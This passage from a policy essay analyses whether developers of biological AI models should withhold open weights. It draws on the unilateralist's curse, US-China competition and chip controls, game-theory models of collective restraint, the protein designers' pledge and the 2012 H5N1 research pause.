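Developers read the same papers and use similar tests, so they tend to make the same errors. If the correlation between any two developers' errors is 0.5 rather than zero, the chance of a mistaken release at V = −1 falls from 58% to 41% with five developers, and from 97% to 65% with twenty. The curse is therefore weaker than the basic formula suggests, but discussion and voting are also less effective, because they can't correct an error that everyone shares. A developer with a very different background, such as a public health agency, could improve the group's judgment more than another protein laboratory could.

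Developers also gain from publishing. If a laboratory's private benefit makes it willing to publish at any estimate above −0.5, its chance of mistakenly publishing when V = −1 rises from 16% to 31%. With five such laboratories, the chance that at least one publishes rises from 58% to 84%. Self-interest also undermines the remedies, because a laboratory that wants to publish has a reason to report a favourable estimate to the group. Honest deliberation may therefore require some of the same changes in incentives as resolving a prisoner's dilemma.

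The model also assumes that a release has the same value whoever makes it. This is roughly true when the AI models are very similar. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes a biological risk test from August 2025 in which an open-weight model from OpenAI scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model, and other leading open-weight models performed comparably. But a laboratory with a weaker model, or one trained without dangerous data, may be right that its own release is safer than its rivals' would be. Some apparent disagreement arises because laboratories are assessing different models, and a laboratory shouldn't discount its estimate for that part of the disagreement. The value of a release also changes once another developer has published, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes broad agreement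 that the risks of openness should be judged against existing alternatives.

Open weights make the curse worse because nobody can withdraw every copy. Bostrom and colleagues point out that if people can undo an action, a mistake mainly wastes effort, unless the damage occurs before anyone notices. A developer that holds back can also reconsider later, which creates another chance to publish by mistake. If five laboratories each decide twice, with independent errors each time, the probability that at least one publishes by mistake rises from 58% to 82%. Offering the model through managed access first would let the developer learn from real use while it can still change its mind.

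Better testing also helps. Halving the typical error reduces the chance that at least one of five developers releases by mistake from 58% to 11%, the same effect as moving from V = −1 to V = −2 in the first table. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* recommends an independent audit before release that includes modified versions of the model, because fine-tuning and added tools can create new abilities. An audit of the original model alone could give every developer the same false reassurance.

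### Is the curse mostly a good thing?

The most awkward objection is historical. Bostrom and colleagues concede that many advances began with people who defied the consensus, and that following their principle in the past might not have improved the world. In their example, the principle seems to imply that Daniel Ellsberg should not have leaked the Pentagon Papers, since most colleagues with access to them presumably opposed leaking them. In the working-paper version of *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) also admitted that the principle could be taken to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church, and called this embarrassing.

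The post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* cites people such as Harriet Tubman and Ignaz Semmelweis as examples of beneficial unilateral action. It argues that conformity and punishment already discourage dissent too much, and that a general rule of deference would slow progress. It says that in areas that need special caution, such as weapons technology, the harms are widely understood and well-meaning people who act alone are only a minor factor. Those who want restraint should therefore base their case on specific harms.

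Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful dissenters may be easier to remember than failed ones. Past scholars may also have been so deferential that the curse brought them closer to the right amount of independence. In that case, removing the curse helps only in fields where scholars are no longer too deferential. Biological AI seems to be such a field, given how strongly academia rewards publication.

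Some of the post's commenters questioned the historical examples. One argued that Galileo and the Church did not share an idea of the common good, so the model doesn't describe their dispute. Others said modern technology can have irreversible global effects that earlier inventions couldn't, and another replied that people in every age could claim theirs was different. The post's demand for specific harms is reasonable, because the curse doesn't determine whether V is negative. Most biological tools are harmless, and their developers can assume by default that publishing is good and apply a lower threshold. But the harms of the more capable models are not widely understood, so well-meaning developers could easily misjudge them.

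The 2013 working paper also raises the concern that the principle could help groups that are already powerful. It gives the example of mafia bosses, whose cartel lasts longer if each defers to the others instead of leaving when he thinks it best. Companies that sell access to biological models would likewise profit from an agreement that nobody will publish weights, even if they all believed it served safety. Including university groups and independent biosecurity experts in the decision would reduce this problem.

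In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts the theory but thinks institutions often manage the curse already. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later stages of development exist to catch such problems. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and his example is research that makes flu viruses more dangerous.

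The more capable biological models fit all three of Armstrong's descriptions. Published weights don't go through anything like a drug trial before people use them, although laboratory skill and DNA screening remain obstacles to misuse. Laws could require a review before release, but most laws are national. Bostrom and colleagues warn that deferring to national laws would recreate the curse between countries, because the country with the most favourable view of a technology is the most likely to allow it.

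## Do developers in other countries make restraint at home pointless?

If the most permissive country sets the limit for everyone, an American laboratory that holds a model back may only be giving an advantage to a laboratory in Shenzhen or London. This argument is usually about China. The Belfer Center, in *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*, argues that competition with China makes American dominance essential and that the United States can't assume its rivals will accept the same ethical limits. It still supports limits, but it considers voluntary restraint too vulnerable to competition and would have licensed auditors enforce biosecurity safeguards on frontier models.

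The race argument combines three claims: that restraint puts a country at a commercial disadvantage, weakens its national security, and makes nobody safer. These claims rest on different evidence, and someone can accept one and reject the others.

### What a country would lose

The history of AlphaFold 3 supports the commercial claim. Its terms barred drug companies from using it, and ByteDance and Baidu were among the developers that built substitutes. Chinese companies also have a strategic reason to fill such gaps. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) write that China's models are almost all open source because their developers want them embedded in technology at home and abroad. They are writing about general-purpose AI, but a drug company that had built its software around a free Chinese protein model would probably be as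 reluctant to switch as a company that had built on a general-purpose one.

A developer loses far fewer users to foreign competitors if its limits are narrower than AlphaFold 3's. Few of Evo 2's users needed it to cover the viruses that Arc left out of the training data, so most had no reason to look for a foreign alternative.

The national security argument for building capable models does not justify publishing their weights. Anyone in Beijing can download published weights on the same day as anyone in Boston, so an American laboratory that releases its best model gives its country no lead over China. Wanting to stay ahead is a reason to keep capable models closed, and the US government has acted on it. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, in June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to two of its most capable models. It later lifted the order for one but still limits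 the other, Mythos 5, to approved American users.

Data exclusion is harder to reconcile with national security, because a model that performs poorly on human viruses is also less useful for designing vaccines against them. A government that wanted a more capable model for defence could commission one and give it only to vetted laboratories. Open models can also bring a country influence through wide adoption, and the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan says they have "geostrategic value." A narrow gap in the training data would hardly reduce that adoption.

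### How close the foreign models are

Chinese developers have trained protein models as large as any in the United States. BioMap, a Beijing company, worked with Tsinghua University on xTrimoPGLM, a protein language model with 100 billion parameters. They described it in a 2023 preprint, about a year before EvolutionaryScale launched its 98-billion-parameter ESM3. Alibaba's LucaOne handles both genes and proteins. The sequencing company BGI helped build Genos, which specialises in the human genome. In ByteDance's own comparison, which may not hold up, its latest structure predictor is better than AlphaFold 3.

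InstaDeep, a London-based company owned by the German vaccine maker BioNTech, built the Nucleotide Transformer, a family of genomic models with up to 2.5 billion parameters. It trained some of them on the genomes of 850 species but left out viruses, explaining that they regulate their genes differently from the organisms it wanted to study. A developer that excludes viruses for scientific reasons, rather than out of concern for biosecurity, might include them as soon as its research interests change.

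Basecamp Research, in London, trains models on DNA that it and its partners have collected from environments around the world. Its database is private, so a competitor would need years of fieldwork to match it. Most developers train on public archives, so their competitors can use the same data.

It is hard to say whether any of these models is comparable to an American one in its potential for misuse. Developers compare their models on ordinary scientific tasks, such as predicting a protein's shape, and a Chinese model that scores the same as an American one on those tasks could be better or worse at something dangerous. Aharony says there seems to be little published work measuring the security-relevant abilities of biological models, and suspects there is little classified work either, since the few people with the right skills are still in training or well paid in industry.

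Outside the frontier language models, about 17 of the models in Epoch AI's database have a documented safeguard. Even if Americans had built 300 of the models, including all 17 with safeguards, under 6% of the American models would have one. The race argument depends on a careful country competing with a careless one. Developers of biological tools seem to set few limits anywhere, so there is little restraint at home for foreigners to exploit.

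The concern that developers abroad won't match restraint at home fits general-purpose AI better than biological models. Goldsmith's *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks* contrasts OpenAI and Anthropic, which have published a good deal about reducing biological risks, with many comparable laboratories abroad that have not committed to the same standards.

### Why chip controls bind weakly

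The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, which might seem to give American developers room to be careful. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the best chip Chinese buyers could get under licence was Nvidia's H200 (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Commerce Department had just tightened the rules again, including for overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power.

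These controls can slow a project that needs tens of thousands of chips, but biological models rarely need that many. A common rule of thumb estimates the arithmetic operations in a training run as six times the number of parameters times the number of letters the model processes. For Evo 2, with 40 billion parameters and 9.3 trillion letters, that is about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations. An H200 chip can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at best, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. Repeating the run would therefore take about 65,000 chip-days, or 1,000 chips for a little over two months. With chips a quarter as fast, finishing in the same time would take 4,000. A large technology company could easily manage this, though it would be expensive for a university.

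Evo 2 is also near the top of the range for training compute. The protein-folding model that took eight processors four weeks to train used 224 chip-days. A laboratory could do that with hardware it already owns, so no plausible export rule would prevent it.

Chip controls may still matter indirectly, because frontier language models need far more computing power than biological models do. If AI agents built on those language models become the usual way to operate biological tools, a country with fewer chips will have fewer or weaker agents. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to develop their own chips, and guessed that they were "many years behind." He was defending his government's policy, so he had reason to sound confident. Even if he is right, the gap does little to hold back developers of biological models, which need few chips.

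### What Chinese guidance asks of developers

Chinese authorities have published advice that resembles what careful American developers do. On 15 September 2025, a national standards committee, TC260, released the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet and AI regulator. The framework covers AI in general, but China Daily reported that it includes the risk that extremists or terrorists could use AI systems to learn about biological weapons, or even to design and make them.

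The document's countermeasures include excluding sensitive training data in high-risk fields, including biological weapons. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) also describe its section on open models as the first authoritative Chinese discussion of their risks. The committee worried that criminals could adapt such models for harmful purposes. Its only proposed remedy was to assess more carefully how flaws spread from one model to others, which Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying.

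An official Chinese document recommends data exclusion, the measure Arc and EvolutionaryScale adopted. But it seems to have been written with chatbots in mind, whose training data include textbooks and scientific papers. Genomes are a different kind of data, so a developer could follow the advice on weapons knowledge without thinking that it applied to the genomes in a public archive.

The framework is also not binding. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes a regulator that has grown cautious about new binding laws and keeps its influence through technical documents like this one. However, Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States would. Within four months of releasing the first version, TC260 drafted a plan for the standards needed to carry it out.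 Ten days after releasing the second, it invited organisations to help write a formal standard for grading AI risks. Alibaba and Huawei contributed to the framework, so at least one company that builds biological models helped write it.

Sheehan and Singer think the framework is aimed mainly at Chinese officials and developers, which makes it better evidence of what Chinese experts believe than a diplomatic statement would be. But they also think that Beijing still gives development more weight than risk, and that political control of content has driven its binding rules so far. Biological misuse is one of nearly thirty risks in the framework, and nobody outside the government knows where it ranks.

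In 2021, Tianjin University, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, drew up the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for scientists. The ten principles are meant as a basis for codes of conduct, and one is that scientists should balance benefits and harms when they publish results. A developer could apply that principle when deciding whether to release a model's weights. But the guidelines are voluntary and predate most of today's biological models, and a scientist who thinks a model is safe could follow them and still publish it.

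### What a government gains from its own restraint

Once an unrestricted biological model is published, anyone can use it against people in any country, including the one it came from. An engineered pandemic would also cross borders, so it would hardly matter where the attack began. In an ordinary arms race, by contrast, a country's missiles threaten its rival's cities and not its own, so it gains by arming regardless of what the rival does.

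The twenty-person laboratory in the first section gave up $100,000 by holding back, although its members would bear almost none of the harm that this might prevent. A country's population would bear far more of it, which gives a government a stronger reason to hold back. The table assumes that the harm would fall evenly on the world's 8.2 billion people and that each decision-maker cares only about its own people.

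| Who decides | Share of the harm it bears | Loss to the world that justifies a $100,000 sacrifice |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory of 20 people | 1 in 400 million | $40 trillion |
| US government | 1 in 24 | $2.4 million |
| Chinese government | 1 in 6 | $600,000 |

A country's sacrifice would be larger than a laboratory's, because it includes lost sales and delayed medicines. If restraint cost the United States $100 million, it would be worthwhile for the country if it prevented at least $2.4 billion in expected losses worldwide. A pandemic costing $10 trillion is easy to imagine after COVID-19, and lowering the probability of one by about 1 in 4,000 would be enough. A selfish government can therefore have good reason to want limits that a selfish laboratory would refuse.

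Safety still depends on the less careful country, so two governments that take the danger seriously are in an assurance game. If one government thinks the danger is slight, the situation is closer to a prisoner's dilemma, and that government will let its developers publish regardless of what the other does.

But a government can restrain many developers at once. Suppose a developer has twenty rivals, twelve American, five Chinese and three elsewhere, each with the release rate used earlier, 0.2 a year. If the developer holds back alone, a substitute appears after three months on average. If all the American developers hold back, it appears after seven and a half months, and if the Chinese developers join them, after twenty. These numbers are invented, but they show why the claim that restraint brings no gain in safety is too strong, since foreign developers shorten the delay without eliminating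 it.

The value of the delay depends on who might misuse the model. A government that wants a biological weapon has scientists, money and secure laboratories, and it can train a model on whatever data it likes, so no limit that Arc or EvolutionaryScale sets will stop it. Restraint mainly hinders terrorist groups and individuals, who depend on what others have published. If Moulange and colleagues are right to expect that well-resourced groups such as state weapons programmes would be dangerous first, restraint by developers does least to address the earliest threat.

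Restraint might still hinder a weapons programme a little, since a published model would save it some work. A contagious agent could also spread back to the country that released it, which gives governments a reason for caution that a terrorist group may lack. Goldsmith similarly accepts that individual states may pursue their own weapons programmes but argues that no state benefits if dangerous open models spread unchecked.

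### What the two governments have agreed

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and they went badly. Attendees told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the discussion to export controls (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). MacCarthy and Schonander partly blame the makeup of the delegations, since the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign-policy officials.

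Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to try again. Their governments held a first AI dialogue in September as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The two leaders then set up what the White House calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue, along with a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the dialogue would meet by November.

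American officials have mentioned biology as a possible subject for AI talks with China. After the September summit, Bessent said that future discussions could cover the spread of biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. In a speech on 10 November, he said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Those tests could include biological ones, but he didn't say so. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that China's public summary referred to AI's risks and benefits in general and did not list specific areas of work.

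Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent afterwards described an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne also quotes him on chips and trade, but not on biology. The two presidents expect to meet again in Miami in December and may discuss biology then, but there is no public sign that their governments have agreed on anything about it.

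The incident channel would probably be of little use for biological models even if it worked well. Most of the examples experts gave in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* involved AI systems breaking into computers or disabling a hospital. People notice such events and can trace them to a model, but no one is alerted when a person downloads a biological model and uses it on a private computer. The first sign of misuse might be an outbreak that nobody connects with software.

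Scientists outside government have gone further. NTI and Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation that works on AI safety, have set up a working group for people who test AI systems' biological abilities. Its members come from organisations in China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) explicitly includes biological models as well as general-purpose ones in the group's scope. The group plans to develop a shared vocabulary and a standard template for reporting results. It will also run an exercise in which members each decide how they would respond to the same test result, to find out whether they disagree about the evidence, the threat or how much risk to accept.

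That exercise addresses part of the problem behind the unilateralist's curse, since developers who interpret the same evidence in the same way are less likely to make very different estimates of the danger. But members may discuss only public information, so a laboratory that wanted to compare unpublished test results with a foreign rival before releasing a model would have to do it elsewhere. The group also won't audit anyone or decide whether a model should be released, so it can't stop a developer that thinks the danger is low from releasing one.

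### Could either side check what the other does?

Xiao Qian, a security scholar at Tsinghua University, thinks cooperation between China and the United States is feasible. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao calls misuse by non-state actors perhaps the most promising area for early progress and names biological misuse as one of two logical places to start. Experts from both countries already discuss the technical questions in unofficial meetings, and Xiao thinks the main obstacles are political. American voters may be less of an obstacle than American politicians. In a poll that NTI commissioned with ReThink Media, 85% of registered voters supported working with China to reduce AI risks. But NTI favours such cooperation, and people often endorse it in general while objecting to its terms.

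MacCarthy and Schonander propose that governments avoid the problem of trust by not negotiating. Each government would tell the other how it tests models and reduces risks, then do whatever it thought sensible for its own reasons. Their precedent is the 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither country made its policy conditional on the other's. This approach suits a government that would want limits even if its rival set none. It helps less in an assurance game, where each side needs some confidence that the other will hold back too.

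The sceptics doubt that such confidence is possible. Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see American proposals to limit any capability as a trap. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no system for checking whether members comply, and Goldsmith says past violations have gone unpunished. A biological model is even easier to hide than a weapons laboratory. An agreement not to train certain models would be close to unenforceable, because inspectors can't search every building that might contain eight graphics processors.

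An agreement not to publish such models would be easier to check. Publication is visible, because a model is of little use to outsiders if they can't find it. Outsiders who have the weights can also test whether the model performs as poorly on the excluded viruses as its developer claims. Neither government could rule out a secret model in the other's weapons programme, but developers' restraint would not stop such a programme anyway. Restraint can affect the supply of models to people who have to rely on published ones, and most of that supply is publicly visible.

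This kind of checking has gaps. Somebody could upload a model under a false name, and a government could say it had no control over a university group that broke the agreement. A model passed around privately might stay hidden for months. Still, each side would learn fairly soon if the other's leading companies and institutes had started publishing what they had agreed to hold back.

Getting such an agreement onto the agenda may be the greater difficulty. MacCarthy and Schonander warn the United States against using the talks to press China to restrict open-source models, because China would see this as an attempt to hold back its industry and because it would contradict the American policy of encouraging open models. Goldsmith thinks the two countries should develop common norms for open biological models. A limit on only the few models with serious potential for misuse would leave nearly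 all of China's open-source industry alone, so Beijing might find it easier to accept. Neither government appears to have proposed such a limit.

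## What makes restraint spread, and what makes it collapse?

Governments have not agreed on which biological models should stay unpublished, so restraint can spread only if developers copy or persuade one another. In an assurance game between two developers, each holds back if it is confident enough that the other will. With dozens of developers, each must consider how many others are holding back, and a small change in that number can determine whether restraint becomes normal or disappears.

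### The tipping point

The economist Thomas Schelling studied choices of this kind in the 1970s. One of his examples was ice hockey players, many of whom played without helmets although they would have welcomed a rule requiring everyone to wear one. A player who wore a helmet when nobody else did was safer, but thought he gave up a slight advantage and looked timid. Schelling compared the payoffs of two choices as the number of other people making each choice changed. The tipping point is the number at which the better choice switches from one to the other.

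Suppose a developer that practices restraint loses 4.4 units of value in users and recognition, and gains 7.2 units multiplied by the share of other developers who also restrain. The gain rises with that share because users have fewer unrestricted models to switch to, and because journals and funders begin to expect limits. The tipping point, above which a developer gains more than it loses, is a share of 4.4/7.2, or about 61%.

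Ten developers already practice restraint, so each sees nine others doing the same. New developers then arrive who would lose so much by practicing restraint that they never will.

| Unrestrained entrants | Others who restrain, as each member sees it | Net gain from restraint |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 of 9 (100%) | +2.8 |
| 3 | 9 of 12 (75%) | +1.0 |
| 5 | 9 of 14 (64%) | +0.2 |
| 6 | 9 of 15 (60%) | −0.1 |

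With five entrants, all ten members keep up their restraint. The sixth entrant is no more reckless than the fifth, but each member now loses slightly more from restraint than it gains. Once one member gives up, the other nine each see only 8 of 15 others restraining and lose 0.6 by continuing, so more of them leave until nobody is left. An outsider who watched the group survive five entrants might have thought it was robust.

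Small changes can also save such a group. A grant that reduced the cost of restraint from 4.4 to 4.3 would lower the tipping point to just under 60%, and the ten would continue their restraint despite six entrants. If a seventh entered, the cost would have to be below 4.05 for their restraint to continue.

Restraint is harder to start than to continue. In a field of sixteen where nobody restrains, a developer that goes first loses 4.4. Every member of a founding group benefits from restraint only if the group has at least eleven members, so that at least ten of the other fifteen developers are also restraining. One solution is a pledge that takes effect only after the eleventh developer signs it, so that nobody takes the loss of going first. Many treaties work this way, taking effect only after enough countries have ratified them.

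Whether restraint spreads can depend more on how developers differ than on their average willingness. Suppose one of ten developers will show restraint whatever the others do. A second will join once one developer has, a third once two have, and so on, until all ten show restraint. If the second developer decides to wait for two others instead of one, only the first will show restraint, even though the group's overall willingness has barely changed. The sociologist Mark Granovetter made this point about riots in 1978. No other developer appears to have followed Arc in excluding viral genomes, but this doesn't necessarily mean that most are unwilling, since one more early follower may be enough to get others to join.

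The straight-line benefit in the example favors restraint. If safety were a pure weakest-link good and developers cared about nothing else, the tipping point would be close to 100%, and one entrant could cause the whole group to abandon restraint. Rivals dropped most of the non-commercial terms they had copied from AlphaFold 3 in roughly this way after Boltz-1 came out without them. A lower tipping point is possible only if restraint also brings benefits that build up gradually, such as a good reputation or a longer delay before a substitute appears.

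### When developers meet again

Developers that expect to deal with each other for years have another reason to hold back, because a rival can respond later to what they do now. Game theorists give the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma letters:

- T, for temptation, is what a developer gets by releasing while the other restricts.
- R, for reward, is what each gets if both restrict.
- P, for punishment, is what each gets if both release.

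A further quantity, δ, is how much a developer values a payoff in the next round compared with the same payoff now. Suppose both developers restrict until one of them releases, and after that both release forever. A developer that keeps restricting gets R in every round, which is worth R/(1 − δ) in total. One that breaks the arrangement gets T once and P from then on, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Restricting is at least as good if

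δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

In the two-developer example, T was 1, R was 0 and P was −1, so δ must be at least one half. Mutual restraint is then possible even though releasing is always better in a single round. It isn't guaranteed, because two developers that each expect the other to release will both release.

A developer's discount factor, δ, reflects both its patience and its chance of taking part in the next round. If a start-up has a 60% chance of surviving to the next round and values a payoff then at 80% of one today, its δ is 0.48, which is just too low to sustain restraint. A doctoral student about to leave for industry has a δ close to zero.

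This condition is harder to meet when a release is irreversible. Companies in a price war can raise their prices again, but nobody can take back published weights, and by the time a rival retaliates, the first developer already has most of its citations. The next opportunity to retaliate may be the next generation of models. If a developer discounts the future by 20% a year and generations are two years apart, its δ per round is 0.64, which is enough. If they are four years apart, δ falls to 0.41, which is too low. Retaliation also means publishing another dangerous model, so a developer that restricts its models for safety may not want to carry out the threat, and its rival may guess this.

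Slow detection similarly makes restraint harder to sustain. If a rival takes three rounds to notice, the developer gets T three times before the rival punishes it, and δ³ rather than δ must be at least one half. This raises the minimum δ from 0.5 to 0.79. Outsiders notice published weights almost immediately, but they can't easily see whether a company has stopped vetting its users properly.

Restraint is hardest to sustain among newcomers. A group that plans to publish one model and move on has no future dealings to lose, and it never agreed to any restrictions. It also has no existing users to protect, so it benefits less than an established developer does when everyone restricts their models. Established developers could punish it by abandoning their own restraint, but that would mostly hurt each other and the public.

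### Developers who copy success

The calculations so far assume that developers work out their payoffs. Evolutionary models instead assume, perhaps more realistically, that people copy whoever seems to be doing well.

In *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, LaCroix and Mohseni (2020) model a population of 100 AI researchers divided into groups, such as laboratories or departments. Each researcher can follow a proposed ethical norm, which means giving up a fraction of what they have, or ignore it. If enough people in a group follow the norm, the group is safe. Otherwise everyone in it, including those who followed the norm, may lose part of what they have. Researchers compare themselves with others picked at random and tend to adopt the strategy of anyone with a higher payoff, but they sometimes try a strategy at random.

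Sometimes all the researchers end up ignoring the norm, and in rare circumstances they all follow it. In intermediate cases, the population can settle into either of two stable states, one in which nobody follows the norm and one in which some follow it while others free-ride. Researchers are more likely to follow the norm when groups are small, when they think failure would be both likely and seriously harmful, and when following it requires little sacrifice, though this last condition is not enough by itself.

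Group size matters because it affects each person's chance of determining whether the group succeeds or fails. One person's choice to follow the norm does so only if the group is otherwise exactly one person short of the number it needs. Suppose a researcher gives up 10% of what they have by following the norm, and the expected loss if the group fails is 50%. Following the norm then benefits the researcher only if their chance of making the difference is above 20%. The table shows the share of the population that must already follow the norm before one more person benefits from joining, calculated from the model's payoffs for a very large population.

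| Group size | If half the group is enough | If everyone is needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24% | 67% |
| 20 | Never pays | 92% |

With groups of five and a threshold of half, cooperation grows from 24% to about 76% and then stops, because most groups now reach the threshold without any one member's help. When everyone is needed, as with a weakest-link good, nobody can free ride and cooperation can become universal. But each member then has to be nearly certain that all the others will cooperate, which is much harder in a group of twenty.

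LaCroix and Mohseni conclude that guidelines should target small, independent groups that people join voluntarily, and should make a few modest demands at a time. This advice is hard to apply to biological models because their analysis assumes that a group's failure hurts only that group. A careful laboratory can't protect itself from a pandemic that began with someone else's model, so the relevant group is everyone able to publish a comparable model. The advice fits better where the penalty is local, as when a funder withdraws from a department that ignored the funder's rules.

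They also assume that people who say they will cooperate do so. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) drop this assumption in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*. In their model, two developers race for a large prize. Working safely costs money and takes longer, but a developer that ignores safety may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has gained.

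If unsafe developers work 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, two unsafe developers finish in two thirds of the time two safe ones would take. Both are better off being unsafe if the risk of losing the prize to a disaster is below 33%, because they then keep it more than two thirds of the time. Between 33% and 78%, they would be better off if everyone worked safely, but copying successful rivals leads them to be unsafe. Above 78%, the same copying leads them to work safely without any outside pressure.

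Before racing, the developers can promise each other to work safely. The promise binds them only if both make it, and either may refuse without penalty. If one promises and then cheats, either an outside institution slows it down or its partner does so, at some loss to itself. Developers who keep their promises work safely with a partner that has also promised, but race against one that refuses.

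This arrangement greatly reduced unsafe behaviour at the intermediate risks where developers needed help, and left them free to take risks when the danger was low. Punishing all unsafe work, even by developers who had promised nothing, also discouraged risk-taking that was good for both developers. However, some developers who broke their promises survived when punishing them slowed the punisher just as much.

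Two of the model's assumptions limit how well it applies to developers of biological tools. In the model, a disaster makes the careless developer lose its prize, whereas an engineered pandemic would mostly harm outsiders, so the advice to leave developers alone when risk is low could be wrong. The model also has only two developers. Han and colleagues expect the race itself to work in much the same way with more, but they left commitments among many developers to later research.

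### A pledge signed by protein designers

Protein designers have made similar promises, but without sanctions. In October 2023, the Institute for Protein Design at the University of Washington held a summit on AI safety that led to a set of community commitments called Responsible AI x Biodesign. According to UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development*, the signatories promised to use AI to benefit society and to avoid research likely to do overall harm or enable misuse.

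Signatories made more specific promises to report worrying research practices and to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders, according to the Institute for Protein Design's *Responsible AI in Protein Science*. The Decoder reported that the statement also calls for testing new AI models before release. Signatories support open access in general but accept that developers may need to restrict a system whose risks they have not resolved.

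The statement attracted signatures quickly. Rosetta Commons' *A global commitment to the responsible development of AI tools* (2024) reports 154 signatories from 28 countries by 15 March 2024, and the total later passed 170. They include David Baker, the institute's director, and other research team leaders. GeekWire noted that Google DeepMind's researchers were not among the early signatories, although Google has its own AI principles.

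Signatures commit individuals rather than their employers. Generate:Biomedicines' *Responsible Use of AI* (2026), for example, reports that several senior people at the company signed as individuals. The organisers did not intend to enforce the commitments, according to GeekWire, so a signatory who broke one would risk only the disapproval of colleagues.

Nobody seems to have published a check on whether signatories keep their promises. The ESM3 team was among the signatories and filtered the training data of its open model, but it might have done that without signing. Epoch AI's survey doesn't show whether signing made a difference, because its figures cover signatories and non-signatories together.

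A breach would also be hard to define. Each signatory decides whether a model poses an unresolved risk, so an optimistic signatory can release a model and still believe it has kept its word. The promise to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen orders is the easiest to verify, because laboratories have receipts, but it limits what people make rather than what models they release. The *Responsible Biodesign Workshop*, a follow-up meeting in January 2025, recommended better screening, an assessment of the risks and benefits of design tools, and regular meetings between scientists and policy experts. More than a year after the original summit, the field was still working out which capabilities called for caution.

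The pledge spread quickly partly because it required so little of its signatories. When a promise is this easy to make, rivals learn little about whether a signatory will keep it once doing so becomes hard. The pledge may still be useful as a list of people who are willing to discuss firmer limits, since they have to find each other before they can reach a tipping point together.

### The bird flu pause

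A pause in research on H5N1 bird flu involved fewer people but required more of them. By late 2011, a Dutch team and a US team had found ways to make the virus spread between mammals. That December, the US government asked the journals *Nature* and *Science* to leave out details that would let others repeat the work, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Call for 60-Day Suspension of Mutant Flu Research* (2012).

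The following month, flu researchers announced that they would stop such experiments for 60 days. MDedge reported that the idea came from only three people: Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, whose teams had done the disputed work, and Adolfo García-Sastre, a flu researcher in New York. Thirty-nine scientists signed the letter announcing the pause, *Pause on avian flu transmission research* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues, 2012).

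The pause lasted about a year, six times as long as planned. Its aims were to explain the benefits of the research and the precautions around it, and to give governments and organisations time to review their policies. In January 2013 the signatories declared the pause over, saying these aims had been met in some countries and were close to being met in others, according to CIDRAP's *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends*.

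Several conditions favoured the pause. A few dozen people led most of the groups able to do the work. They knew each other, expected to go on working in the same field, and needed journals to publish their results, so a laboratory that carried on secretly would have found it hard to get any credit. The two teams with the most to gain from continuing also helped organise the pause, which removed the rivals a cautious group would have feared most. Those who signed up to the 60-day pause gave up little at first, and by the time they were giving up a lot, leaving early would have embarrassed them.

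Fear of outside rules may also have helped. The researchers were under heavy public criticism and preferred a short voluntary pause to a longer one imposed by governments. If that fear did contribute, the pause is weaker evidence that rivals will restrain themselves without outside pressure.

The pause on H5N1 transmission research ended because most of the signatories had never wanted to give up the research. When they announced the pause, MDedge remarked on how firmly they stood behind the work. Before the end of 2012, the three organisers publicly argued for resuming it in *The Pause on Avian H5N1 Influenza Virus Transmission Research Should Be Ended* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka). A developer of a biological model could similarly postpone publishing its weights while others test the model or improve screening. But publishing the weights can't be undone, so the pause would be useful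 only to the extent that people used the time well.

### Mirror bacteria

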